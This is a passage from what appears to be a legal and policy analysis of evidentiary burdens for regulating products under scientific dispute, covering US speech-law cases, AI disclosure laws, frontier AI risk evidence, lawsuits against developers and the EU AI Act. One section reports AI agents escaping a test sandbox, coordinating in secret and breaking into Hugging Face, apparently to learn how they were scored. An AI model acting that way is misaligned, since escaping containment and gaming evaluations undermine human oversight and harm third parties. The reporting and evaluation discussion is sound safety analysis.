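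Measuring the effect of Loper Bright would require the same count for an earlier period. The figures are also weak evidence of how courts treat disputed science, because most of the disputes were about an agency's legal powers. They do suggest that a new rule is more likely to lose in court than a routine order, which makes sense if new rules more often use an old statute in a new way.

Later cases on disputed products have often been decided on procedure, including those over the EPA's quail test and the FDA's refusals of flavoured e-cigarettes. But the duty to give reasons could become weaker. Pierce hopes it will not, but he thinks the Supreme Court could make a good case for overruling State Farm, since the APA does not mention most of what that decision requires. The justices have kept applying it so far, including in *Wages and White Lion*. If they abandoned it, agencies could adopt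 precautionary rules with less explanation, and repeal them with less explanation under a new president.

### What belongs in the record

At the National Academies workshop, Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, concluded that agencies need strong and careful records. Because judges rely on that record, an agency that expects a battle of experts has to prepare for it before it issues the rule. The cases suggest that the file should contain:

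1. The legal argument, kept apart from the science. The agency should say what it thinks the statute requires it to show, and why its evidence would also meet a somewhat stricter reading.
2. The data, models and calculations, published with the proposal. The EPA had explanations in its spreadsheets during the quail dispute, and they did not help.
3. A list of the assumptions, with a reason for each and an estimate of how the result changes if the assumption is wrong. The agency should say which of them are policy choices.
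4. The names and qualifications of its own experts, any disagreement among them, and a reply to the other side's strongest studies. Criticising the weakest ones is not enough.
5. An answer to every comment that could change the outcome if it were true, even if the answer seems obvious.
6. The alternatives, including milder measures, stricter ones and any option already in an existing rule.
7. An explanation of whether the rule still makes sense if a court removes part of it or some of the companies drop out.

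A file like this takes a long time to build. The government issued about 60 notices on car restraints, and the phase-in of passive restraints began 17 years after it first proposed them in 1969. Regulators of a product that changes every few months cannot work that slowly. They can save time by proposing a narrower rule, which leaves them fewer scientific claims to defend.

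## When a rule compels or limits speech

An American legislature needs hardly any evidence for an ordinary safety law. A challenger has to show that no plausible reason could support the law, and the Supreme Court said in 1993 that the reason can be "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data." An agency needs more, because it has to explain its decision and point to facts that a reasonable person might accept. But if a rule forbids or requires speech, the First Amendment usually puts the burden of persuasion on the government.

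A legislature could probably ban velarin, the invented varnish additive, on evidence of a 40 per cent chance that it causes cancer. If it instead left velarin on sale and made the maker print "velarin causes cancer" on the tin, it might well lose in court. This can look backwards, since the ban is the heavier measure. The usual defence is that a government with power over what people say about a risk can protect its own mistakes from criticism. The maker of a banned varnish can still tell the public that the ban is wrong, while the labelling law makes the maker argue against itself. However, protecting speech in this way can push a cautious regulator towards a ban.

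### The levels of scrutiny

A law's level of scrutiny is the degree of suspicion with which judges treat it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three levels that courts apply to compelled statements. The first row of the table adds the test for laws that do not affect speech.

| Standard | Typical law | What has to be shown | If the evidence of risk is disputed |
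|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A limit on a product | The challenger must rule out every plausible reason for the law | The law stands |
| *Zauderer* review | A company must state plain facts about what it sells | The statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial public interest, and not unduly burdensome | The law can stand if nobody disputes the statement itself |
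| Intermediate scrutiny | A limit on advertising | The public interest is substantial, and the law directly advances it without going further than necessary | The government needs real support for its view |
| Strict scrutiny | A law that singles out speech for its content | The interest is compelling and the law is narrowly tailored to it | The law usually falls |

*Zauderer* was a 1985 case about a lawyer whose advertisement promised clients no legal fees if they lost but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The version of intermediate scrutiny in the table comes from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about a ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. Both tests apply to commercial speech, which at its core means advertising. Judges disagree about how far commercial speech extends beyond that and about when the lenient *Zauderer* test applies.

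Two Florida cases show how much support intermediate scrutiny requires. In 1993 the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on accountants approaching business clients uninvited. Florida said such approaches led to fraud, but it offered no studies or examples, only the opinion of a former head of its accountancy board. Two years later the Court upheld, by five votes to four, a rule that made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims. The Florida Bar had put together a 106-page summary of surveys and complaints. The dissenters correctly objected that the summary contained little about samples or methods, but the majority did not require statistical proof. Qualitative evidence can therefore justify a limit on commercial speech, although an expert's unsupported opinion may not be enough.

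### Television, video games and TikTok

In 1992 Congress ordered cable companies to carry local broadcast channels because it expected them to drop many of those channels and weaken free television. The companies said the law interfered with their choice of programmes. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), five justices applied intermediate scrutiny, because the law did not depend on what any channel said, and upheld it. They asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether its prediction was right. The evidence included a survey in which 280 of 912 stations said cable systems had dropped or refused them. The four dissenters thought it did not show that broadcasting was in danger.

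California relied on *Turner* to defend its ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. It admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm, but argued that the legislature could predict one from the psychological research. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), Justice Scalia rejected the comparison. Because the ban restricted games based on their content, he applied strict scrutiny, under which the state bore the risk of uncertainty and "ambiguous proof will not suffice". He found that nearly all the studies showed only correlation, and that the effects were tiny, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. California's main expert had also conceded that television violence had effects of about the same size, yet the state had not restricted cartoons.

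Scalia was a little unfair to the research, because some of it consisted of experiments, which can show cause and effect. Their weakness was that making a loud noise in a laboratory is very different from committing violence outside it. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have deferred to the legislature. These studies would have been enough to uphold an ordinary safety law, just as an unproved medical theory was enough in the Lake Superior case.

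In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court returned to deference. Congress feared that China would obtain data on 170 million people through TikTok, so it ordered the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to American users. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and chose intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data was unrelated to what people posted. They upheld the law unanimously, citing *Turner*'s deference to legislators' predictions and China's long record of collecting information on Americans.

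The D.C. Circuit had upheld the same law even assuming that strict scrutiny applied, so the level of scrutiny does not fully explain why the law was upheld. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the government on national security, and Congress had the support of intelligence agencies. The federal government could make a similar argument about AI models that help people build weapons, but a state legislature would find it harder.

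### Two warnings about disputed science

In 2015 the city of Berkeley ordered shops to give phone buyers a notice saying that the federal government limits exposure to radio waves, and that people who carry a connected phone in a pocket "may exceed the federal guidelines for exposure to RF radiation". The phone industry's trade association argued that there was no good evidence of harm. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the notice stand under *Zauderer*. It did so even though the Supreme Court had put new weight on the word "uncontroversial" a year earlier, when it struck down a notice about abortion that California required of pregnancy centres.

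The judges acknowledged the disagreement over the radiation's dangers but, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note, saw nothing in the notice that made shops "take sides in a heated political controversy". Nobody disputed that the federal limits existed or that a phone held against the body might exceed them, and federal rules already required manufacturers to print similar advice in their manuals. Judge Friedland, dissenting in part, thought ordinary readers would take the notice to mean that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe, which Berkeley had not tried to prove. In 2020 a trial judge held that federal law overrode the notice requirement, after the federal communications regulator objected that the notice exaggerated the danger.

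The warning on glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, went further. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", mainly on animal evidence. Because of that classification, California law required a warning that the state knew the chemical to cause cancer. The EPA and regulators in several other countries had concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. Farming groups and Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, sued.

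California offered softer wording, and its last version reported both the international agency's classification and the EPA's disagreement. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected every version by two votes to one. The court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because each version gave the impression that glyphosate was dangerous, a disputed claim. It also held that the warning failed intermediate scrutiny, partly because the state could have run its own information campaign.

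The two panels probably ruled differently because they meant different things by "controversial". The 2019 judges looked for a political dispute, while the 2023 judges thought a serious scientific one was enough. The judges also treated Berkeley's notice as a statement about a federal guideline and California's warning as a statement about cancer. By that distinction, a regulator can require companies to repeat an agreed fact even where scientists disagree about its importance. But this explains the rulings less well, because the final glyphosate wording was also literally true and told readers more about the disagreement than Berkeley's notice did.

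That leaves open how much disagreement makes a warning controversial. If a manufacturer could create a controversy by hiring a counter-expert, few warnings would survive. The glyphosate decision does not go that far, because the disagreement there was between public agencies. A court could apply something like Mr Justice Green's tests from the plain-packaging case, and ask whether the dissenting experts are independent and have addressed the research that contradicts their views.

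### xAI and California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they trained it on. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and size, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued when the law took effect in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend it, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March.

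Bernal first decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He wrote in the opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), that a buyer might want to know whether a developer had used certain medical data. xAI said the state was really trying to influence the output of xAI's models by exposing supposed bias in their data. Bernal answered that the bias language came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the law itself.

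The judge was inclined to regard the required facts as uncontroversial but hesitated to use *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has rarely applied outside misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he found it too early to say whether the summaries were useful enough to consumers or whether the law required too much. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning later, but not a likelihood. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he also criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

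California will have the burden of justifying the law at trial, but Bernal treated the lack of information as a reason to rule against xAI. That is open to question because, in a 2004 case about internet pornography, the Supreme Court said that when the government has this burden in a speech case, courts ruling before trial must treat the challengers as likely to win unless the government shows otherwise.

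xAI appealed, calling the order "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports the filing). In a brief to the Supreme Court in another case, xAI (2026) had already argued that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit. California defends the law as a way of giving the public transparency. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarises a brief from that free-speech organisation, supports a relaxed standard for laws that make accurate information about commercial products available.

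The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate reports. Judges' questions are only a rough guide to their votes. The judges had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

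### What the climate ruling means for published risk assessments

The climate decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came nine days before that hearing and suggests how the court might treat AI laws that require more than a list of datasets. Business groups had challenged two California laws. The first requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, including those from the energy they buy, and, from 2027, the emissions of their suppliers and customers. The second requires them to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

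The Ninth Circuit voted two to one against blocking the requirement that companies report their own emissions. The majority called the reports factual and useful to investors, and likened them to "product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). For intermediate scrutiny, the state also had evidence that the measure worked, as studies had found that emissions fell by 7 to 8 per cent where governments required such reports.

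The other two duties probably violate the First Amendment. The judges did not regard reports about suppliers' and customers' emissions as commercial speech, because the reports concern third parties' conduct. They applied strict scrutiny, and the state had no evidence that these reports reduce emissions. Companies would also often have had to estimate the figures from industry averages. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the climate-risk reports failed because they required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputations, and to make value judgements on a politically contested subject. The majority thought the state could encourage voluntary reports instead.

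Judge Bennett would have blocked both laws. In his view, emissions figures do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026). All of this concerns only who is likely to win, and the case has gone back to the trial court.

California and New York also require frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and California requires public disclosures about their risk assessments. By analogy with the climate case, a developer that publishes which evaluations it ran and how the model scored is reporting facts about its own operations, while one that has to publish the probability that its model will help someone cause a catastrophe is making a forecast that depends on what strangers do with the model. That forecast has the weaknesses of both the climate-risk reports and the reports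 on suppliers.

A state would have some good answers. An AI risk assessment describes the product that customers are buying, whereas the climate reports described risks to the company itself. In 2024, when the Ninth Circuit blocked a law requiring social media companies to report on their moderation, it suggested that a state may make companies disclose policies they already have. Making developers publish their own safety framework, in their own terms, is closer to that than making them assess risks the state has defined. Large developers already publish risk reports, which a state could cite as evidence that such reports are a normal part of selling AI. But developers could cite the same reports to show that voluntary reporting is a milder alternative, which counted against California in the climate case.

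### Reporting privately to a regulator

A law can avoid some of these difficulties by having developers send their assessments to a regulator in confidence. Companies already give regulators information that courts seldom treat as speech, such as tax returns and reports of drug side effects. Confidentiality also makes it easier to show that the law goes no further than necessary, because the company does not have to deliver the government's message to its customers.

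A rule that requires companies to report risks can face strict scrutiny even if the reports stay confidential. California's 2022 law on children's online safety required companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request, and the state had to keep them confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, because companies had to write down opinions about which lawful speech might harm children. The court added that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be unobjectionable. On that reasoning, a required report on whether an AI model can help design a pathogen should be easier to defend than one on whether its answers spread misinformation.

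The regulator should also be able to show that it uses what it collects. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially report the names of their major donors to the state. The state said it needed the names to detect fraud, but it had hardly ever used them to start an investigation, and it had accidentally put nearly two thousand of the confidential forms online. That case was about freedom of association, so it applies only loosely to a company's test results.

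Private reporting prevents outside researchers from checking developers' assessments. A legislature could partly solve this problem by requiring developers to publish facts, such as test methods and scores, and send their forecasts privately to the regulator.

A government that wanted to keep dangerous research secret would need much stronger evidence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider classifying AI research as the United States classifies nuclear secrets. Courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think a requirement to get approval before releasing a model would fare better in court, partly because the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. That question is unsettled, and a developer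 who wanted to release weights openly would have good reason to litigate it.

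## What the evidence on frontier AI risk consists of and who disputes it

A government that wants AI developers to hand over test results or risk assessments has to explain why it thinks their models are dangerous. It can cite tests of what the models can do, controlled trials, incident investigations, expert surveys, and developers' safety reports on their own products. Much of this evidence concerns biological weapons and hacking, the dangers researchers have tried hardest to measure.

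### A test, a survey and a trial

In April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and several partners published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in a virus laboratory, such as why an experiment has failed. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent and outscored 94 per cent of the experts.

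A test like this is inexpensive, and researchers can give the same questions to every new model to see how fast scores rise. But it measures only answers to questions and doesn't require lab work such as growing a virus. The score can be too low if the testers did not draw out the model's full ability, or too high if the model saw similar questions in training.

In a survey published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with good records to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the same test. With protections built into the models and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA, the median fell back to 0.4 per cent.

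At face value, the extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, which a regulator could weigh against the cost of a rule. But nobody has seen an epidemic that AI helped to cause, so the specialists could not check their guesses against past cases. They also underestimated AI progress. The typical specialist did not expect a model to reach that score before 2030, but o3 appeared to have reached it before the survey came out.

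A randomised trial published in February 2026 came closer to testing whether AI helps people without training do the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices harmless tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

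Too few people succeeded for the trial to detect a moderate effect, so the apparent lack of one is inconclusive. A rough calculation gives a range from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

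The trial is good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into virologists. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step, or about later models. Developers had replaced the models it tested by the time the results came out, and a regulator who waits for trials will always have this problem.

### What happened at Hugging Face

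In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and Hugging Face published accounts of the incident, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined parts of it. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

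An investigation like this settles whether an agent can escape. Before July a developer could call such an escape hypothetical. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself now calls this one a "warning shot". But one incident doesn't show how often escapes happen, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tests passed without trouble. These agents were also being tested on hacking, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents that do other work, such as booking flights.

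METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The break-in is therefore evidence about evaluations as well as about hacking. If agents look for ways to learn how they are scored, a good score may show only that they found one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, can supply the missing rate. It runs models repeatedly in simulated settings, where an attack hurts nobody, and counts how often they misbehave. One set of its tests had 122 runs, which is enough to reveal common behaviour but not rare behaviour. Something that never happens in 122 runs could still happen about 2.4 per cent of the time, and a company that starts 100,000 agents a day would then see it 2,400 times a day. Models may also behave differently in real use than in a simulation.

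### What developers publish about their own models

Developers know the most about their models, and the larger developers publish reports on them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its report described a small trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, so it released the model with stricter protections.

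A company has little reason to exaggerate a finding that costs it money, so such an admission is more believable than a reassurance. However, the plans existed only on paper, and the novices in the later trial had a smaller advantage, if any, when they had to do hands-on work.

The developer also chooses the tests, the threshold and what to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft search assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it happened. Companies could make their reports more useful by saying whether they paid outside testers, how much time and access the testers had, and whether the testers were free to publish bad results.

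### From a test score to a harm

Researchers say a test is valid for a claim if its results support that claim, so a test can be valid for one claim but not another. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend asking what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the results support the claim.

GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65 per cent. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence of ability in other sciences or on open-ended questions, and it does little to support some developers' claims that their models can reason like graduate students.

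Salaudeen and colleagues list five things to check about a test. It should cover all the relevant cases, agree with other established measures, measure the ability it is meant to measure, and hold up in other settings. Its users should also consider what happens if others misread the results. The guide deals mainly with claims about ability, but Salaudeen and colleagues say the same checks apply to claims about risk.

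The virology test does well on the first of these checks if the claim is that a model knows how laboratories solve problems. Regulators usually want to make the much stronger claim that releasing the model makes an attack more likely. That claim has several parts, and each needs its own evidence.

| What the regulator has to believe | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model can solve laboratory problems | The virology test |
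| It helps people do things they could not do with the internet alone | The trial with 153 novices |
| Somebody who wants to do harm would try, and could get the materials | Police and intelligence records, expert judgement |
| The developer's protections would not stop them | Attempts by outside testers to get round the protections |

The evidence is strongest in the first row and gets weaker further down, so a critic can accept every test score and still doubt the conclusion. But a regulator does not always need strong evidence in every row. If the rule only requires more testing, a high score in the first row may be enough reason to investigate the second.

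Showing harm from the break-in at Hugging Face takes fewer steps of inference, because the unauthorised access was itself a harm. Evidence about hacking is therefore closer to what courts have usually seen than evidence about biological weapons is. The dispute over hacking is about how much worse the harm could become.

### Who warns and who doubts

Some of the most serious warnings come from people who build the models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" (National Herald, *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*). David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI and resigned, said the risks were much larger than those of a nuclear power station meltdown. Their reasons are mostly about control, because developers train models instead of programming them and cannot fully explain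 why a model does what it does. AI agents have already taken actions nobody asked for, and companies are having AI do more and more of their research.

When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. They also worried about American competitiveness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", though he signed a narrower transparency law a year later. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

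Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, asks about marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with existing computer systems. He thinks governments should keep to existing law until researchers understand this risk. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. The laboratory trial was designed to answer it for novices and found that AI made at most a modest difference.

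These people often seem to contradict each other when they are discussing different claims. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a figure like Amodei's, which nobody calculated from data, but it doesn't apply to how often an agent breaks out of a simulated environment, which testers can count. Lofgren's word "hypothetical" still describes mass casualties, since there has been no such case, but it no longer describes agents that attack outside computers. In early 2025, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, written by 96 experts, treated hacking with AI as a risk with only partial evidence, and the evidence has grown since.

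### Whether to wait for better evidence

Many of the doubters call for "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. This is reasonable for bans, because rules written for one year's models may fit the next year's badly. Waiting also does less harm if good evidence is likely to arrive soon.

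Casper and colleagues think too high a standard of evidence makes that evidence harder to get. Companies disclose selectively, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. For example, a researcher can count openly racist answers, but subtler bias in how a model describes people is harder to detect. Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about 39 per cent of the time, so those successes were weak evidence of safety.

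They also point out that companies fund much of the research. They found that Bommasani's article did not disclose five co-authors' ties to companies that regulation might affect. A later note said only that some authors had unlisted affiliations.

Their least convincing argument is the comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels, whose defenders also asked for more evidence. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and his words do resemble today's calls for more evidence on AI. But by 1965 researchers had already published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer. The doctor was wrong because he ignored good evidence, so his example cannot show that it is wrong to ask for evidence that does not yet exist.

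The two camps disagree less about policy than their arguments suggest. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce information, and list 15 goals for such rules. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since made similar proposals. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, and collect reports of harm after release. They also want legal protection for independent researchers, because testing a model's protections requires trying to get round them, which many developers' terms of service forbid. They suggest agreeing in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears, so that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan.

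The case for waiting assumes that evidence will turn up, but companies that would rather not be regulated hold much of it. That case is therefore much weaker against a rule that requires tests than against one that stops a product. A sceptic can still object that bad tests will mislead the government, and the gap between the virology score and the laboratory trial shows that this is a real danger.

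### Company warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, citing the developers' own statements as evidence against them. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the 63-page complaint seeks an order forbidding the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best ones on that date. The nonprofits also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

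The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. They say the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with public health or property, and cite past incidents and the danger of worse ones. They also cite a California law that prevents a developer from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously.

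Courts usually exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove their own truth. California makes an exception for statements by the opposing party or people authorised to speak for it, so the nonprofits can probably use many of the executives' warnings. An AI company that now calls the danger speculative would have to explain its own public warnings, and a regulator defending a rule could also quote those warnings.

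The warnings vary a good deal in value. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs cite a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He said it in June, months before OpenAI existed, and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Even Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, written by someone who had brought an earlier case against OpenAI, says Altman was probably joking.

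Anthropic gave a more considered warning in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission two days before the suit. Athrappully reports that the company said a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Lawyers draft such filings carefully, but they have a reason to include every imaginable risk, because investors may sue over one the company left out. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is possible, but poor evidence of how likely one is.

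The technical investigations matter more than any of these statements, because a judge can ask what the investigators saw. The plaintiffs cite the Hugging Face break-in and agents that entered government systems without permission. These incidents show that the developers' controls have failed. Hetzscholdt objects that the plaintiffs equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it, and notes that nobody can predict aircraft or medicines with complete certainty either. That is a fair point about the evidence, but regulators require manufacturers to test aircraft and medicines before selling them, so the comparison also supports regulating AI.

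### Why a lawsuit is harder than a rule

As plaintiffs in this case, the nonprofits carry the burden of persuasion. A legislature could act on a prediction without proving it, and a court would review an agency's rule with some deference.

The plaintiffs also have to show that they were harmed themselves before the court considers the danger. Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. National Herald reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI. That may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in a dispute between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna.

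The standard of proof is a harder question. If the plaintiffs had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, even Amodei's estimate of one in four would fall short. They will presumably argue that they need only prove an unreasonable risk, much as the regulator in the Benzene case had to prove a significant risk and not a death. Under the action threshold from that discussion, a 25 per cent chance justifies a restriction if the harm is more than three times the cost of the restriction. A judge, unlike a legislature, can apply that reasoning only if a law permits it.

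Courts can also decline to decide. In the earlier case, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court in 2025 to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI proved it safe, and OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. California judges may likewise refuse an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to settle complex economic policy, and freezing an industry seems as clear an example as any. The order would bind only five companies, and somebody would have to decide whether a new model was "more capable" than the old one, so the court would face the question of what test scores mean.

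*Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (Kang, 2026) reported lawyers' doubts about such suits two months before the nonprofits filed theirs. In mid-November the case was days old and no judge had ruled on the freeze. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

State governments have asked for narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and would work with states on rules for the whole industry instead of one company. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They seek penalties and an order barring the company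 from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Florida's request was still pending when the nonprofits sued.

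## What a regulator would have to prove to require AI evaluations

The European Commission can test frontier AI developers' models without first convincing anyone that frontier AI is dangerous, because EU legislators settled most of that question when they adopted the AI Act in 2024. The nonprofits that sued five of those developers in November 2026 do have to convince a judge of the danger.

### The computing threshold in the EU

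The Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks specific to the most capable models and could apply where they significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording is close to the test Congress adopted for air pollution after the lead case.

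Under *Article 51*, the European Commission's official text of the classification rule, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if the developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion) to train it. The developer can rebut this presumption, but without it the Commission could spend years arguing about whether a model fits the definition.

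Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of "its specific characteristics". If the arguments do not persuade the Commission, the model stays in the strict class. The developer therefore carries the burdens of both production and persuasion.

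A developer could argue, for example, that its training run went badly and that the model does poorly on every relevant benchmark. It could hardly make the usual industry objection to a precautionary rule, that the danger is unproven. Even if nobody has proved that AI helps terrorists, that is equally true of every other model, so it is not a specific characteristic of this one.

However, the rebuttal does not quite match the presumption. The Act treats the computing used in training as evidence of what a model can do, but a developer rebutting the presumption has to disprove a risk. The developer with the failed training run could easily show that its model is weak, but it could not prove that nobody will ever misuse it. The Commission ought to accept evidence of weakness, since the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities, but the text leaves room for dispute.

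For models below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case itself. It can designate a model using criteria that include benchmark results, autonomy, the tools the model can use and the number of users. The criteria, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contain another presumption, that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for new reasons.

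The main advantage of a computing threshold is that computing is easy to count, but it measures the resources used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so the Act requires the Commission to update the threshold. Legislators who use a proxy like this accept that it will cover some low-risk models and miss some high-risk ones, in order to avoid a scientific dispute over each model.

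### What the Commission has to show at each step

A developer whose model is in the strict class has to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer also has to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not name specific tests. A code of practice that the Commission approved in 2025 is more specific and covers help with biological and other weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer can rely on the code to show that it complies. A developer that follows neither the code nor an official standard has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

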